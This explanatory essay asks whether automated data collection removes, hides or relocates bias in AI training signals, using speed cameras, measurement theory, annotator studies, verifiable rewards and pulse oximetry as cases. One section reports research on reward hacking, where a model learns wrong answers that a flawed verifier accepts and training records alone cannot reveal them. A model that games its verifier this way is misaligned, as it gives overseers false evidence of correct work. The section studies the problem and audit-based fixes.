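# Does automating data collection remove bias from AI training signals, or hide it?

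## The question and the answers people give

A training signal is the set of labels, measurements or rewards from which an AI system learns what to predict or do. A program meant to find pneumonia, for example, needs chest X-rays, each paired with an answer that is treated as correct. A program meant to flag dangerous drivers needs driving records and some indication of which drivers were dangerous. Training adjusts the program's output to match the signal as closely as possible, so the program also learns any consistent mistake in the signal.

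Most training signals used to come from people. A radiologist labelled an image "pneumonia", or a paid worker picked the better of two chatbot answers. A growing share now comes from other sources. Sensors turn physical quantities into numbers, as a radar unit does with speed. Logging software records what people do while they use a product, such as continuing a chat, copying text or moving the mouse. When a company trains on this behaviour, engineers call the signal implicit feedback, because no one asked the users for an opinion. Web crawlers follow links and save the pages they reach. A language model then learns to predict the next word of the saved text, so the text itself supplies the correct answers. Automatic graders, or verifiers, mark a model's answers right or wrong, for instance by running code against tests. Training a language model to produce answers that a verifier accepts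 is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

People often describe these newer sources as objective because no person judges each case. People disagree about whether using them removes distortion from the signal, moves it elsewhere or only makes it harder to see, partly because they use the word "bias" to mean different things.

### Two meanings of bias

People often want a system to predict something that can't be measured directly, such as health need or dangerous driving. Researchers call this a construct, and they call the observable quantity that stands in for it a proxy. A proxy's construct validity is how well it captures the construct. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives the credit score as a proxy for creditworthiness and describes three ways a proxy can fail. It can be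 too simple, as when a college equates success with grade average. The method of measurement can differ between groups, as when a factory watches one site more closely than another and so counts more mistakes there, even if the workers are equally careful. The accuracy of measurement can also differ between groups, as when doctors miss a condition more often in some patients than in others and the record holds only diagnoses.

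Measurement errors are random or systematic. Random error has no pattern and averages out as data accumulate, but systematic error depends on who or what is measured and remains however much data anyone collects. A reading is m = c + b + e, where c is the true value, b is the systematic error for the group the case belongs to, and e is the random error. If a radar unit's random errors are typically about 2 mph, the average of 10,000 independent readings has a random error of about 2/√10,000 = 0.02 mph. If the same unit reads vans 1 mph too high, the average for vans is still 1 mph too high whether there are 10,000 readings or ten million.

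The same holds for trained models, as Suresh and Guttag argued in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), an earlier version of their paper. If measurement errors are purely random and there is enough data, a model learns what it would have learned from correct measurements. This holds for noise in a numerical label, but random noise in the inputs usually weakens the relationships a model finds, even with unlimited data. The 2021 version describes two colleagues who try to fix biased models by adding data. One has a model that misses heart attacks in women, and it improves when she adds more women's records. The other has a hiring model, trained on people's ratings of candidates, that underrates women. Adding more women doesn't change this because the new ratings have the same bias as the old ones.

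The first sense of "bias" is systematic error. The second is a value judgement in a measurement, meaning a choice about what matters or which mistakes are worse. A hospital makes such a choice when it prefers sending ten healthy people for a second scan to missing one tumour, and a better scanner can't show whether that choice is correct. So a person who calls a machine unbiased may mean that it is equally accurate for everyone, which is sometimes true and can be tested. Or they may mean that nobody's view of what matters went into it, which is much harder to believe after looking at how a particular machine works.

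### Five choices in one speed camera

A speed camera produces about as mechanical a record as exists. People still make choices at five points along the way.

First, someone decides what to measure. The construct is dangerous driving, and the proxy is speed above the posted limit. The proxy is reasonable, since the US Federal Highway Administration's *Speed Safety Camera Program Planning and Operations Guide* (2023) attributes roughly a third of American road deaths over two decades to speeding, and faster crashes cause more severe injuries. But it omits tailgating and drunk driving, and someone also has to choose the limit. *Guidance on the Enforcement and Disposal of Speeding Offences* (Hatton, 2025), written for the UK's National Police Chiefs' Council, mentions limits meant to moderate traffic flow or improve air quality. A driver may exceed one of these limits without endangering anyone.

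The British government's *Speedmeter, traffic light and prohibited lane enforcement camera handbook* (Hatton, 2022) sets out how a device earns official approval. An approved device may read at most 2 mph too high, or 3% too high above 66 mph. This tolerance limits over-reading, the error that would fine an innocent driver. Worrying more about that than about letting a speeder go is a value judgement, though one that most people would share. The camera's design also affects which drivers it catches. A camera that measures speed at a single spot misses a driver who brakes for it and accelerates afterwards, while a pair of cameras that times a car over a stretch of road catches that driver.

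Officials also choose where and when the camera points. This is a form of selection, the process that decides which people, places or moments get into the record. Avon and Somerset Police (2025) do not require a history of collisions before they enforce on a road. Community feedback and speed data can be enough, and officers may work up to a kilometre either side of a surveyed point. The Federal Highway Administration also accepts community input, but cautions that it is uneven across a city and that using past speeding tickets to place cameras may reinforce earlier unfair enforcement. New York and Seattle spread their cameras geographically, partly for this reason. If two neighbourhoods have equally fast traffic, the one that complains more may be the only one to get a camera, and therefore a record of speeding.

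The threshold determines which readings count as speeding events. In a 30 mph zone, the British guidance puts the device tolerance at 32 mph but recommends action only from 35. Avon and Somerset Police explain the margin by consistency and equipment calibration, but calibration accounts for only 2 of the 5 mph, and the rest is policy. Hatton concedes that publishing the thresholds has created a "pseudo speed limit" to which many drivers adjust. American programmes are more lenient. In a survey that the Federal Highway Administration reproduces, the average threshold in residential areas was 11 mph over the limit, and thresholds in school zones ranged from 1 to 15 mph over, depending on the agency. A radar reading of 38 mph in a 30 zone therefore counts as a speeding event under the British guidance but not under the average American residential threshold. Auto Express' *UK speed camera tolerances*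 reports that speeding fines in London went up when the Metropolitan Police cut its margin from 10% plus 3 mph to 10% plus 2. Other things may also have changed in London, but a lower threshold alone will produce more recorded speeders from the same traffic.

Finally, staff discard some records. They reject photographs that show two vehicles in the detection zone or a plate they cannot read. British police exempt emergency vehicles when the limit would hinder their work. In American jurisdictions that fine the driver rather than the owner, reviewers compare the photograph with the registration, and some places have reportedly dismissed up to 20% of recorded violations because the driver and the registered owner were of different sexes. If more family cars are registered to husbands than to wives, reviewers will unintentionally discard more records of women driving their husbands' cars than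 of men driving their wives' cars, and a dataset built from the remaining tickets will understate how often women speed.

Suppose an insurer trains a model on those tickets to predict dangerous driving. Each ticket shows a speed, place and time, but the tickets don't include driving on roads without cameras, the cars going 34 mph or the discarded photographs.

### Removal, concealment, relocation

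The hope that machines will remove human distortion is older than computers. Daston and Galison (1992), in *The Image of Objectivity*, trace it through the scientific atlases of the nineteenth century, whose makers turned to photographs and self-recording instruments because they distrusted their own urge to interpret. The two historians call this ideal mechanical objectivity. It valued the machine for patience and constant attention, and above all for having no wishes. In their phrase, machines offered "freedom from will". They are describing the ideal, and they also record how it disappointed the people who held it. (*Truth to nature*, the older ideal, had asked the expert to judge which specimen was typical, and the new one regarded exactly that judgement as the danger. *From daguerreotypes to algorithms* (2016) applies the same history to present arguments about algorithms and experts.)

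The claim that automation removes bias is strong, within limits, in traffic policing. An officer can let one driver off and fine the next, whereas a camera applies the same threshold to every passing vehicle. The Federal Highway Administration calls speed cameras "inherently objective" and suggests that they may reduce enforcement bias because they do not select speeders by personal characteristics. It adds that the choice of sites and the burden of fines can reintroduce unfairness.

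*Hand Labeling Considered Harmful*, an O'Reilly article, argues against labelling AI training data by hand. It says that hand labels carry the labellers' prejudices into the model, cost too much, and can't be explained later because there is rarely a record of who did the labelling or why. It also puts label error in the best-known datasets at 5% or more, which is hard to reconcile with the 3.4% average it gives for ten common test sets. Neither figure separates random error from systematic error, so neither is evidence of bias in the first sense.

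According to a disclaimer in the article, one of its writers was chief executive of Watchful, a firm whose product the article lists among the alternatives to hand labelling. Thoughtworks, a consultancy that later built Watchful's technology into its own services, names that chief executive as Shayan Mohanty. AI Council, a conference organiser, lists a talk by Mohanty that makes the same case in nearly the same words. This commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine the argument's two weak points.

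One claim is that models often do better with ten times as many slightly noisier machine labels. This is true when the noise is mostly random, but not when it depends on the group, as in the example of the vans above. The article recommends weak supervision, in which an expert writes rules and software applies them to the data. Its example is a rule that marks a medical transcript as "surgery" if it contains the word "anaesthesia". A tired human reader would make scattered mistakes on such transcripts, but the rule will mislabel every patient who had anaesthesia for something other than surgery.

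But anyone can read the rule, which is a great advantage. The article acknowledges that this method encodes expertise "(and hence bias)" and recommends it because the encoding can be inspected. On a SuperDataScience podcast, *The Perils of Manually Labeling Data for Machine Learning Models*, Mohanty made the milder claim that there will always be bias and that it is useful once someone has defined it as an explicit parameter. This is a claim that automation makes human judgement easier to see, which is different from claiming that it removes bias.

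People who hold the concealment view think automation hides bias. The standard text is Gitelman's collection *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron*, essays by historians and media scholars. In the introduction, Lisa Gitelman and Virginia Jackson argue that data are always "cooked", because somebody has to imagine a thing as data and then generate it before anyone can collect it. Data seem to come before any argument, so people take them as given, and enthusiasm for more data can turn into "a faith in their neutrality". Their example is photography, which its pioneers presented as light drawing by itself, without an artist, although a photographer had chosen where to stand, where to point the lens and when to take the picture. Similarly, a speed camera works without a photographer, but somebody decided where to put it, where to point it and what would trigger it.

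Gitelman and Jackson expressly deny that they are calling objectivity a myth. They also expect everyone to agree that data are never wholly raw, which suggests that this part of their argument settles little. A speed measurement can be thoroughly "cooked" and still be accurate to 1 mph for every driver. Their psychological claim matters more. They argue that people who know somebody made the data will stop asking who made them once a machine delivers them.

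The third answer is that automation relocates bias. It removes one source of error while others remain or appear, and only measurement, case by case, can show the net effect. Suresh and Guttag do not use the term "relocation", but they supply the reasoning. They object to the phrase "biased data" because it treats data as separate from the process that produced it. The 2019 version of their paper divides that process into functions, including s, which selects the cases that enter the dataset; r, which turns each case's true features into recorded ones; and t, which does the same for labels. Repairing one function leaves the others unchanged. A city that replaces traffic officers with cameras changes t, but s stays the same if the same officials keep choosing the same streets.

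New instruments can also introduce errors that no observer made. Daston and Galison describe an X-ray atlas by the German radiologist Rudolf Grashey, who wanted to keep artists' interpretation out of the images. By 1905 it was clear that some parts of the body did not show up on the plate, and that some shapes on the plate matched nothing an anatomist could find by dissection. X-rays removed the artist's interpretation, but doctors had to learn a new set of distortions.

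### What would count as evidence

The claim that automation removes bias leads to the clearest prediction. Suppose people and a machine record the same events, and both records are compared with a more trusted measurement. If automation removes a bias, the human record will be wrong by different amounts for different groups, and the machine's record will not. If the machine's errors differ between groups just as much as the human errors do, automation has not removed the bias.

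Showing that automation hides bias requires evidence that the machine's record contains an error or a value judgement, and that people are less likely to notice or discount it than if a person had produced the same record. The first claim requires an audit, which checks a sample of signals against better information about what they are meant to measure. The second requires an experiment on the people who use the results. An audit alone can show only that the data are flawed.

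Relocation is the hardest answer to refute because nearly any mixed result fits it, and that is a weakness. It is useful only if its proponents say beforehand which errors will disappear and which will remain. For the speed camera, the natural prediction is that errors from an officer's discretion at the roadside should shrink, while errors from the choice of road, limit and threshold should persist. If cameras also eliminated the second group, or left the first unchanged, relocation would have failed in that case.

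*The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a recorded outcome differs between groups, the data cannot show whether the groups really differ or the measurement is at fault. Finding out takes evidence from outside the automatic record. If medical spending is used as a proxy for health need, for example, one can check whether it rises and falls with the number of chronic conditions patients have. Astronomers had an early version of this problem when they timed stars crossing a wire. Impulsive observers pressed the button early and cautious ones late, each by a fairly constant amount. The observatory could correct for this "personal equation" by comparing them with a standard observer. An observer working alone would have had no reason to doubt the times, because they would have looked consistent.

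The errors that can be found in speed camera data depend on what the data is compared with. A second, better radar beside the camera will reveal only poor calibration. Officers' stops on the same road will reveal the effect of discretion. Finding the effect of selection requires measuring speeds on streets without cameras. Testing whether speed is a good proxy for danger requires crash data, but these records seem less trustworthy as a reference. Whether an American crash counts as speeding-related depends on a charge against a driver or on what the attending officer judged and wrote down, and the Federal Highway Administration acknowledges some uncertainty about how officers decide. If camera data and crash reports disagree about which roads are dangerous, either could be wrong.

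## Measurement theory: what automation can remove and what it can conceal

Psychologists, survey researchers and political scientists often measure things, such as intelligence or social class, that have no fully trusted reference to check against. Their methods, known as measurement theory, replace one check against a better instrument with several weaker checks. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought these methods to computer science and argued that people there too often treated a measurement as if it were the thing being measured.

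A procedure, called an operationalisation, always links the construct to the number. Even height requires one, because somebody has to decide whether shoes and hair count, and standing height is little use for designing a wheelchair user's kitchen. Errors from a ruler are mostly random, but errors in self-reported heights on dating websites are systematic, because men and women both exaggerate, and men do so more often and by more.

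The same thing can happen when no one has to report the data. The British benefits system Universal Credit measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid into their account during a one-month window that began when they applied. Jacobs and Wallach take the case from Human Rights Watch, which found that someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so could lose benefits. The system had recorded each payment correctly, but the rule that turned payments into a monthly income caused an error, which affected people with irregular paydays most.

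### Checks on one automatic signal

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish reliability, which is whether repeating a measurement gives similar results, from construct validity, which they divide into seven facets. Suppose an employer installs software that counts keystrokes and then trains a model on the counts to predict which employees are productive. The checks for reliability and validity would go roughly as follows.

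| Check | Question | Keystrokes as a measure of productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the result stay the same when the construct does? | Probably good for someone doing the same work in two similar weeks |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Yes at the extremes, since an author who typed nothing all month has probably not written the report |
| Content validity | Does the procedure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Poor, because the software misses phone calls and thinking but counts private messages |
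| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? | Unknown until someone compares the counts with assessments of finished work |
| Discriminant validity | Does it follow something it shouldn't? | Yes, it will give a low score to an employee who dictates because of a wrist injury |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes that nobody used in building it? | Unknown until someone checks whether high counts precede projects finished on time |
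| Hypothesis validity | Does it bear out what researchers have good reason to believe about the construct? | Doubtful, since experienced programmers may solve a problem in fewer lines |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Employees who know about the software will type more |

Content validity is the hardest of these to settle because people may disagree about what productivity is. Even if they agree, the measure has to vary with productivity in the right way, and an employee who types twice as much isn't necessarily twice as productive.

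Machines tend to do best on test-retest reliability, the only check in the table that the employer can run using the software's logs alone. The others require somebody to look at the work, the workers or the consequences. But automatic scores can fail even this check. In one case that Jacobs and Wallach take from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, an experienced New York teacher was rated by a formula based on pupils' test scores and got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

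Convergent validity can mislead if the second measure shares the flaw of the first. A count of mouse movements would probably agree with the count of keystrokes. COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. That definition includes false arrests and omits crimes that lead to no arrest. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that rely on arrests, but the agreement would not reveal these errors.

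The makers of COMPAS called their approach "an objective method". Jacobs and Wallach reply that measurement always involves assumptions and so is "never objective". This seems too strong, because people can test assumptions, and Jacobs and Wallach themselves treat validity as a matter of degree. Measuring with a tape measure also involves assumptions, but it rarely misleads anyone. Their more useful criticism is that calling the score objective hides the choices that went into it.

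The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the interpretation of a test score, not to the test itself. A keystroke count, for example, can be valid as a measure of keyboard wear and invalid as a measure of something else. Messick described two main ways an interpretation can fail. The measurement can leave out part of the construct, or it can pick up something that doesn't belong to it, as a mathematics test does when its questions are hard to read. He noted that this unwanted part can be reliable. A poor reader will lose marks on the mathematics test every time, so repeating the test won't expose the problem.

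He also separated two kinds of bad consequence. One comes from a flaw in the measurement, as when the software penalises the employee with the injured wrist. The other can follow from an accurate measurement. If an accurate measure of productivity leads the firm to dismiss its older staff, the dispute is about policy. These correspond closely to the two senses of "bias", systematic error and value judgement.

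### Where the error comes from

Knowing that a signal has failed a check doesn't tell anyone whether a machine would do better. For that, it helps to split the systematic error into parts according to where it arises. For the average of a group:

recorded signal = construct + proxy gap + instrument error + selection effect + observer error + noise

The proxy gap is the difference between the construct and the quantity that stands in for it, once both are on the same scale. Instrument error comes from the device, such as a radar unit that overstates the speed of vans. The selection effect is the difference between the recorded cases and the whole group. Observer error comes from the person who judges or records the case, such as an officer who lets some drivers off. Noise is the random error that remains. Comparing two groups cancels out any error that is the same for both.

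Automation can reduce observer error more than any other kind of error. If no person judges the case, observer error is zero, but an automatic grader trained on human ratings will copy the raters' prejudices, which then count as instrument error. Noise usually falls as well, because machines are more consistent than people and extra readings are easy to take.

Automation can reduce or increase the selection effect. A camera records every car that passes, which no officer could do, but a phone app records only people who have the phone. Instrument error may be larger or smaller than the error of the human eye it replaces. The proxy gap stays the same if the machine records the same quantity the human did. Often it can't, so an employer who used to ask managers about the quality of work counts keystrokes instead. The gap may then grow, and better hardware will not reduce it.

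The errors can also offset each other. Suppose a proxy understates group B by 5 points and raters, who know this, add 3 points back, so the record is 2 points too low. A machine that records the proxy accurately removes the raters' adjustment, which was strictly speaking an observer error, and leaves the record 5 points too low.

### A worked example: raters and a sensor

In this invented example, every member of groups A and B has a true score of 50. Human raters score group A correctly on average and group B 4 points too low, and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 20. A sensor also scores group A correctly on average, but it scores group B 3 points too low, with a standard deviation of only 2.

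An analyst takes 100 readings from each group. The true gap between the groups is zero, but bias makes the expected gap 4 points for the raters and 3 for the sensor. The standard error, which is how far the estimated gap typically strays from its expected value, is √(20²/100 + 20²/100) ≈ 2.8 for the raters and √(2²/100 + 2²/100) ≈ 0.28 for the sensor. With the raters, most estimates would fall between about −1.5 and 9.5, and a conventional significance test would detect a gap in about 29% of studies. With the sensor, most estimates would fall between 2.4 and 3.6, and the test would detect a gap practically every time. Switching to the sensor therefore reduces the bias by a quarter but makes the analyst far more likely to conclude, wrongly, that the groups differ.

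This would also happen with enough human ratings. With 10,000 per group, the raters' standard error would be 0.28 too. Machines make it much cheaper to collect that many.

The sensor also removes a warning sign. Two raters who score the same person often differ by 20 or 30 points, while two of these sensors usually differ by 2 or 3. A manager who sees the same applicant scored 35 and 70 will probably ask how the scoring works, and might discover the group bias in the process. This would be partly luck, because if all the raters mark group B down by 4 points, that bias doesn't make their scores differ.

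A smaller bias can even produce a larger disparity in decisions. Suppose now that true scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that a program selects everyone with a recorded score of at least 50. Half of group A pass with either method. In group B, 43% pass with the raters but only 38% with the sensor. The pass rate depends on the bias relative to the total spread of recorded scores, and the raters' noise widened that spread, which reduced the effect of their bias.

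The sensor is still much more accurate. It misclassifies about 6% of group A and 12% of group B, while the raters misclassify roughly 35% of each. But nearly all the sensor's errors in group B fail people who should pass. The sensor is the better choice for minimizing errors. Someone who cares most about equal pass rates might keep the raters, although correcting the sensor would be better than either.

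### What disagreement between people can reveal

Human labelling errors can be broken down in a similar way. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) models an annotator's label as the true label plus three kinds of error: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies, and situational noise such as tiredness. Because labels are categories, the sum is a hidden score that determines how likely the annotator is to choose the correct label.

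In their illustrations, two annotators mislabel the claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression, because the item is difficult. One annotator is consistently wrong about vitamin D and bone fractures, while the other, who has medical expertise, is consistently right. Another labels a claim about Venus correctly one day and incorrectly the next.

The framework also allows for tasks with no single true label. One person may always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another never does. Neither is wrong by their own standard, so Chew and colleagues add a term for stable differences in interpretation.

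The researchers tried this on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their answers. Two months later, the same four reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, errors varied most between items, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale, compared with 0.30 between annotators. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error, but the researchers had inferred ambiguity from the annotations, so some of that association is circular.

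The pattern reversed when an error was defined as a label that its own annotator later rejected. The standard deviation was then 1.19 between annotators and only 0.05 between items. A third analysis examined how the four annotators judged one another's labels. The typical label had about a 90% chance of acceptance. Judges varied in strictness about as much as items varied in difficulty, and some pairs of annotators agreed more than others.

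Chew and colleagues conclude that the annotators' disagreements mostly reflected stable differences in interpretation. Four annotators is a very small sample for estimating how much people differ, and they acknowledge that some pairs may have agreed because they used the same shortcut or learned from the same examples. The design still separated several sources of error, but only because several people labelled each item and then returned to it.

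If one automatic labeller replaces the four annotators, situational noise largely disappears. The labeller's own tendencies affect every item, and nobody can estimate them because there is no second labeller to compare it with. An ambiguous sentence still gets a label, but no split vote marks it as ambiguous. Where people would disagree about what a sentence means, the labeller applies one interpretation, which comes from whoever wrote its rules or chose its training examples. Developers can recover some of this information by running several labellers, provided they were not all built from the same data.

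Human disagreement also doesn't reveal biases that all the annotators share. The first analysis treats the consensus as the truth, so it would count a prejudice common to all four annotators as correct. Applied to the raters in the worked example, it would detect the noise but not the 4-point bias.

### Thresholds and value judgements

Suppose a blood test measures a protein with no error. The protein averages 10 units in healthy people and 14 in people with a certain disease, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. If a laboratory labels everyone above 12 as sick, it misses about 16% of the sick and mislabels about 16% of the healthy. If it lowers the cutoff to 11, it misses only 7% of the sick but mislabels 31% of the healthy. A more precise test can't remove this tradeoff, because some healthy people have more of the protein than some sick people.

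Inductive risk is the danger of accepting a false conclusion or rejecting a true one. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that it makes ethical judgment an essential part of science. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies one, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

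The philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025) summarises her main example, in which toxicologists decide how strong the statistical evidence must be before they conclude that dioxin caused cancer in laboratory animals. A lenient standard gives more false alarms, which burden industry with unnecessary regulation, while a strict one misses more real effects, which harms public health.

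Suppose a patient is sick with probability p, missing a sick patient does harm M, and a false alarm does harm F. Sensor readings don't contain M or F. Labelling the patient sick has an expected harm of (1 − p)F, and labelling the patient healthy has an expected harm of pM, so the "sick" label does less expected harm when p is greater than F/(F + M). A hospital that would accept up to ten needless scans to avoid missing one tumour has M = 10F, so it should label a patient sick when the probability is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%.

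The best reply is that scientists don't need to choose a threshold. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) imagined a scientist testing whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. The vaccine might be for children or for pet monkeys, and confidence that is high enough for monkeys may be too low for children. If the scientist only accepts or rejects the batch, either the doctor or the vet gets the wrong answer. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report a probability and let each of them decide.

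Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of p accepts the hypothesis that the probability is p, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't need to accept such hypotheses either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also conceded that real science looks different, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without giving their degree of confirmation.

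Uygun Tunç and Tunç also object that if scientific standards can't settle where the threshold belongs, social values won't either, because people disagree about those even more. They add that a significance test only establishes whether a pattern in the data is real, and that scientists accept a theory based on many kinds of evidence. This is a fair defence of a slow science like toxicology, but it helps less with training data, where a label often rests on a single reading.

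Jeffrey's proposal works quite well for many training labels. Suppose the laboratory records a 0.3 probability of disease instead of "sick" or "healthy". A standard training penalty for a label p and a model's output q is −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)], which is smallest when q = p. The model therefore learns the probability, and each hospital can apply its own threshold later. With yes-or-no labels, a laboratory that uses the 9% threshold calls this patient sick, while one that uses 50% calls the same patient healthy. A model trained on either set of labels learns the laboratory's policy along with the disease, and nobody can recover the 0.3. Similarly, users can apply their own threshold to a file of raw speeds but not to a file of speeding tickets. Machines often make it easy to keep the original number, which is an advantage over a human verdict.

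But someone still has to specify whether 0.3 is the probability of any tumour or only of one that would shorten the patient's life. The proposal also fails when a signal serves as a reward, because the training program acts on it directly, without a separate decision by a doctor or vet. A verifier that runs 20 tests on a piece of code could return 19/20 instead of "fail". Using 0.95 as the reward would then treat the code as 95% as good as perfect code, even if the failed test checked whether customers' passwords were protected.

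Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, takes a similar middle position on learning algorithms in general. He finds some arguments that these algorithms must contain value judgements too hasty, but agrees that using the algorithms in practice introduces such judgements.

### Why a verifier's record does not expose its mistakes

A mistaken reward also changes what the model produces next. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) examines what developers can learn about such mistakes from the training process.

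Moya and colleagues consider a model that receives a prompt x and produces an answer y. The verifier returns R(x, y) = 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it, while c(x, y) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training program uses R but not c. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so its only possible mistake is to accept a wrong one, which they call a hack.

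Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The probability of a correct answer is then p(1 − q). Training raises p, but a hack and a correct answer both earn 1, so the reward doesn't favor either. If acceptance rises from 60% to 90% while the share of hacks rises from 30% to 60%, correct answers fall from 42% to 36%, but the developers see only the average reward, which rises by half.

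In one simulation, the change in correctness during training depended on how common hacks were among accepted answers at the start. When hacks made up 10% of those answers, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout the recorded period. Hacks that are already common earn more of the reward, so training tends to reinforce them more.

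Suppose the developers save everything, including every prompt, answer, verdict and change to the model's parameters. Moya and colleagues compare two possible cases, one in which all accepted answers are correct and one in which some are hacks. If training starts with the same model and makes the same random choices in both cases, both runs draw the same first prompt, the model gives the same answer, and the verifier returns the same verdict. The training program therefore makes the same update, and the second step again begins with identical models. The same is true of every later step, so the two records never differ. If the random choices vary, the records vary too, but each possible record has the same probability in both cases.

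Proposition 4.1 shows that any alarm that relies only on the record must go off equally often whether or not there are hacks. If it detects hacks 80% of the time, it also goes off 80% of the time when there are none.

Proposition 4.2 supposes that the developers already know that hacks exist and want to identify them. For any assignment of correctness c that includes both correct answers and hacks, another assignment, R − c, swaps the two. The record is the same under both assignments, so a program that uses it to judge a particular answer will give the same judgement under both and be right under exactly one. Its error rates under the two assignments therefore add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

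Without identifying hacks, developers can't guarantee that a correction will make them less likely without also making correct answers less likely (Proposition 4.3). Under the opposite assignment, hacks and correct answers swap places, so a correction that succeeds under one assignment fails under the other. This also applies to the common precaution of penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The penalty limits how much the model changes, but doesn't ensure that it changes for the better.

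All three propositions are about guarantees that hold for every possible assignment, but many assignments are absurd. In arithmetic, the opposite assignment might make 2 + 2 = 5 correct and 2 + 2 = 4 a hack. Anyone who knows arithmetic can rule that out, and then the proof no longer applies. The record includes the full text of the answers, so a developer who understands the task and reads some of them knows more than the propositions assume. So does a developer who keeps a second set of tests that the verifier doesn't use. This extra knowledge removes the obstacle, but it might still not be enough to find the hacks.

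The proofs also assume that the verifier stays the same, so they don't cover a developer who adds tests halfway through, because those tests add new information. Dropping the assumption that the verifier accepts every correct answer doesn't help, because it only adds to the possibilities that we can't distinguish using the record.

Developers who rely only on the record are in much the same position as the astronomer who timed stars without a colleague. The propositions also imply that more detailed logs and longer training runs don't help if all the information about correctness comes from the same verifier.

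### What audits add

An audit, in this setting, shows whether a particular accepted answer is correct, and so rules out every assignment that disagrees. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct the training by pushing the model, at each step, away from the hacks that auditors have found. Before applying this correction, they remove any part of it that would change how fast acceptance is growing. Accepted answers are either hacks or correct, so any probability the correction takes from hacks goes to correct answers.

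Their theorem requires the audits to cover every hack that the model might produce. It also gives a limit on the share of hacks at time t:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

Here λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effective it is at the least favourable moment, and D is the maximum pull of the verifier's reward towards hacks. The first term is what remains of the original hacks and shrinks over time. The second approaches D/4λκ, so if the reward keeps favouring hacks, some may persist however long training continues. A stronger correction lowers this limit.

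They also tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, and 30% of the examples in the model's initial training were hacks. With ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When auditors checked every accepted answer during training, 97.2% were correct, and when they checked a random quarter, 95.2% were. The experiment made cheating unusually easy, so it is weak evidence of how often real verifiers fail this badly. The results suggest that partial audits can be enough, although the theorem assumes complete ones.

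The correction depends on accurate audits and on how developers choose which answers to audit. To estimate the effect of all hacks from a sample, the method weights each audited hack by one divided by its chance of selection, so a hack with a one-in-four chance counts four times. Very small chances produce very large weights, which make the correction unstable. Answers with no chance of selection, such as those in a language that no auditor can read, contribute nothing to the estimate, so the model can keep earning rewards for hacks among them.

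## Sensors checked against a reference measurement

Hospitals can check a pulse oximeter far more directly than anyone can check a chatbot's answers. The oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a fingertip, that estimates how much of the haemoglobin in a patient's arteries is carrying oxygen. To check it, staff draw blood from an artery and measure the same quantity with a co-oximeter, a laboratory analyser that doctors treat as the reference. Oximeter readings also go into the hospital records that developers use to train medical AI, so errors in the readings can end up in the training signal.

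### How the oximeter turns light into a number

A pulse oximeter shines red light (about 660 nanometres) and infrared light (about 940 nanometres) through the finger and measures how much gets through. Blood that is short of oxygen absorbs more of the red. Skin and bone absorb light too, but by a steady amount, while arteries swell with each heartbeat and briefly block a little more. The device therefore looks at how much the light changes with each pulse, as a fraction of the average light T, and divides the red result by the infrared one:

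R = (ΔT_red / T_red) / (ΔT_infrared / T_infrared)

This should cancel anything that dims the light by a constant factor. If melanin, the pigment in skin, blocked exactly half the red light, it would halve both ΔT_red and T_red and leave R unchanged.

The manufacturer then determines which oxygen level corresponds to each value of R. Healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while staff take arterial blood samples. The manufacturer fits a line to the results, SpO2 = C1 − C2·R, where SpO2 is the oxygen saturation that the device displays.

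Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, explain why melanin doesn't cancel out in practice. The light-emitting diodes in ordinary oximeters produce a range of wavelengths, typically more than 20 nanometres wide, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more. The red light that gets through dark skin therefore has a slightly longer wavelength, at which blood with and without oxygen looks more alike. This lowers R, which raises the displayed oxygen level.

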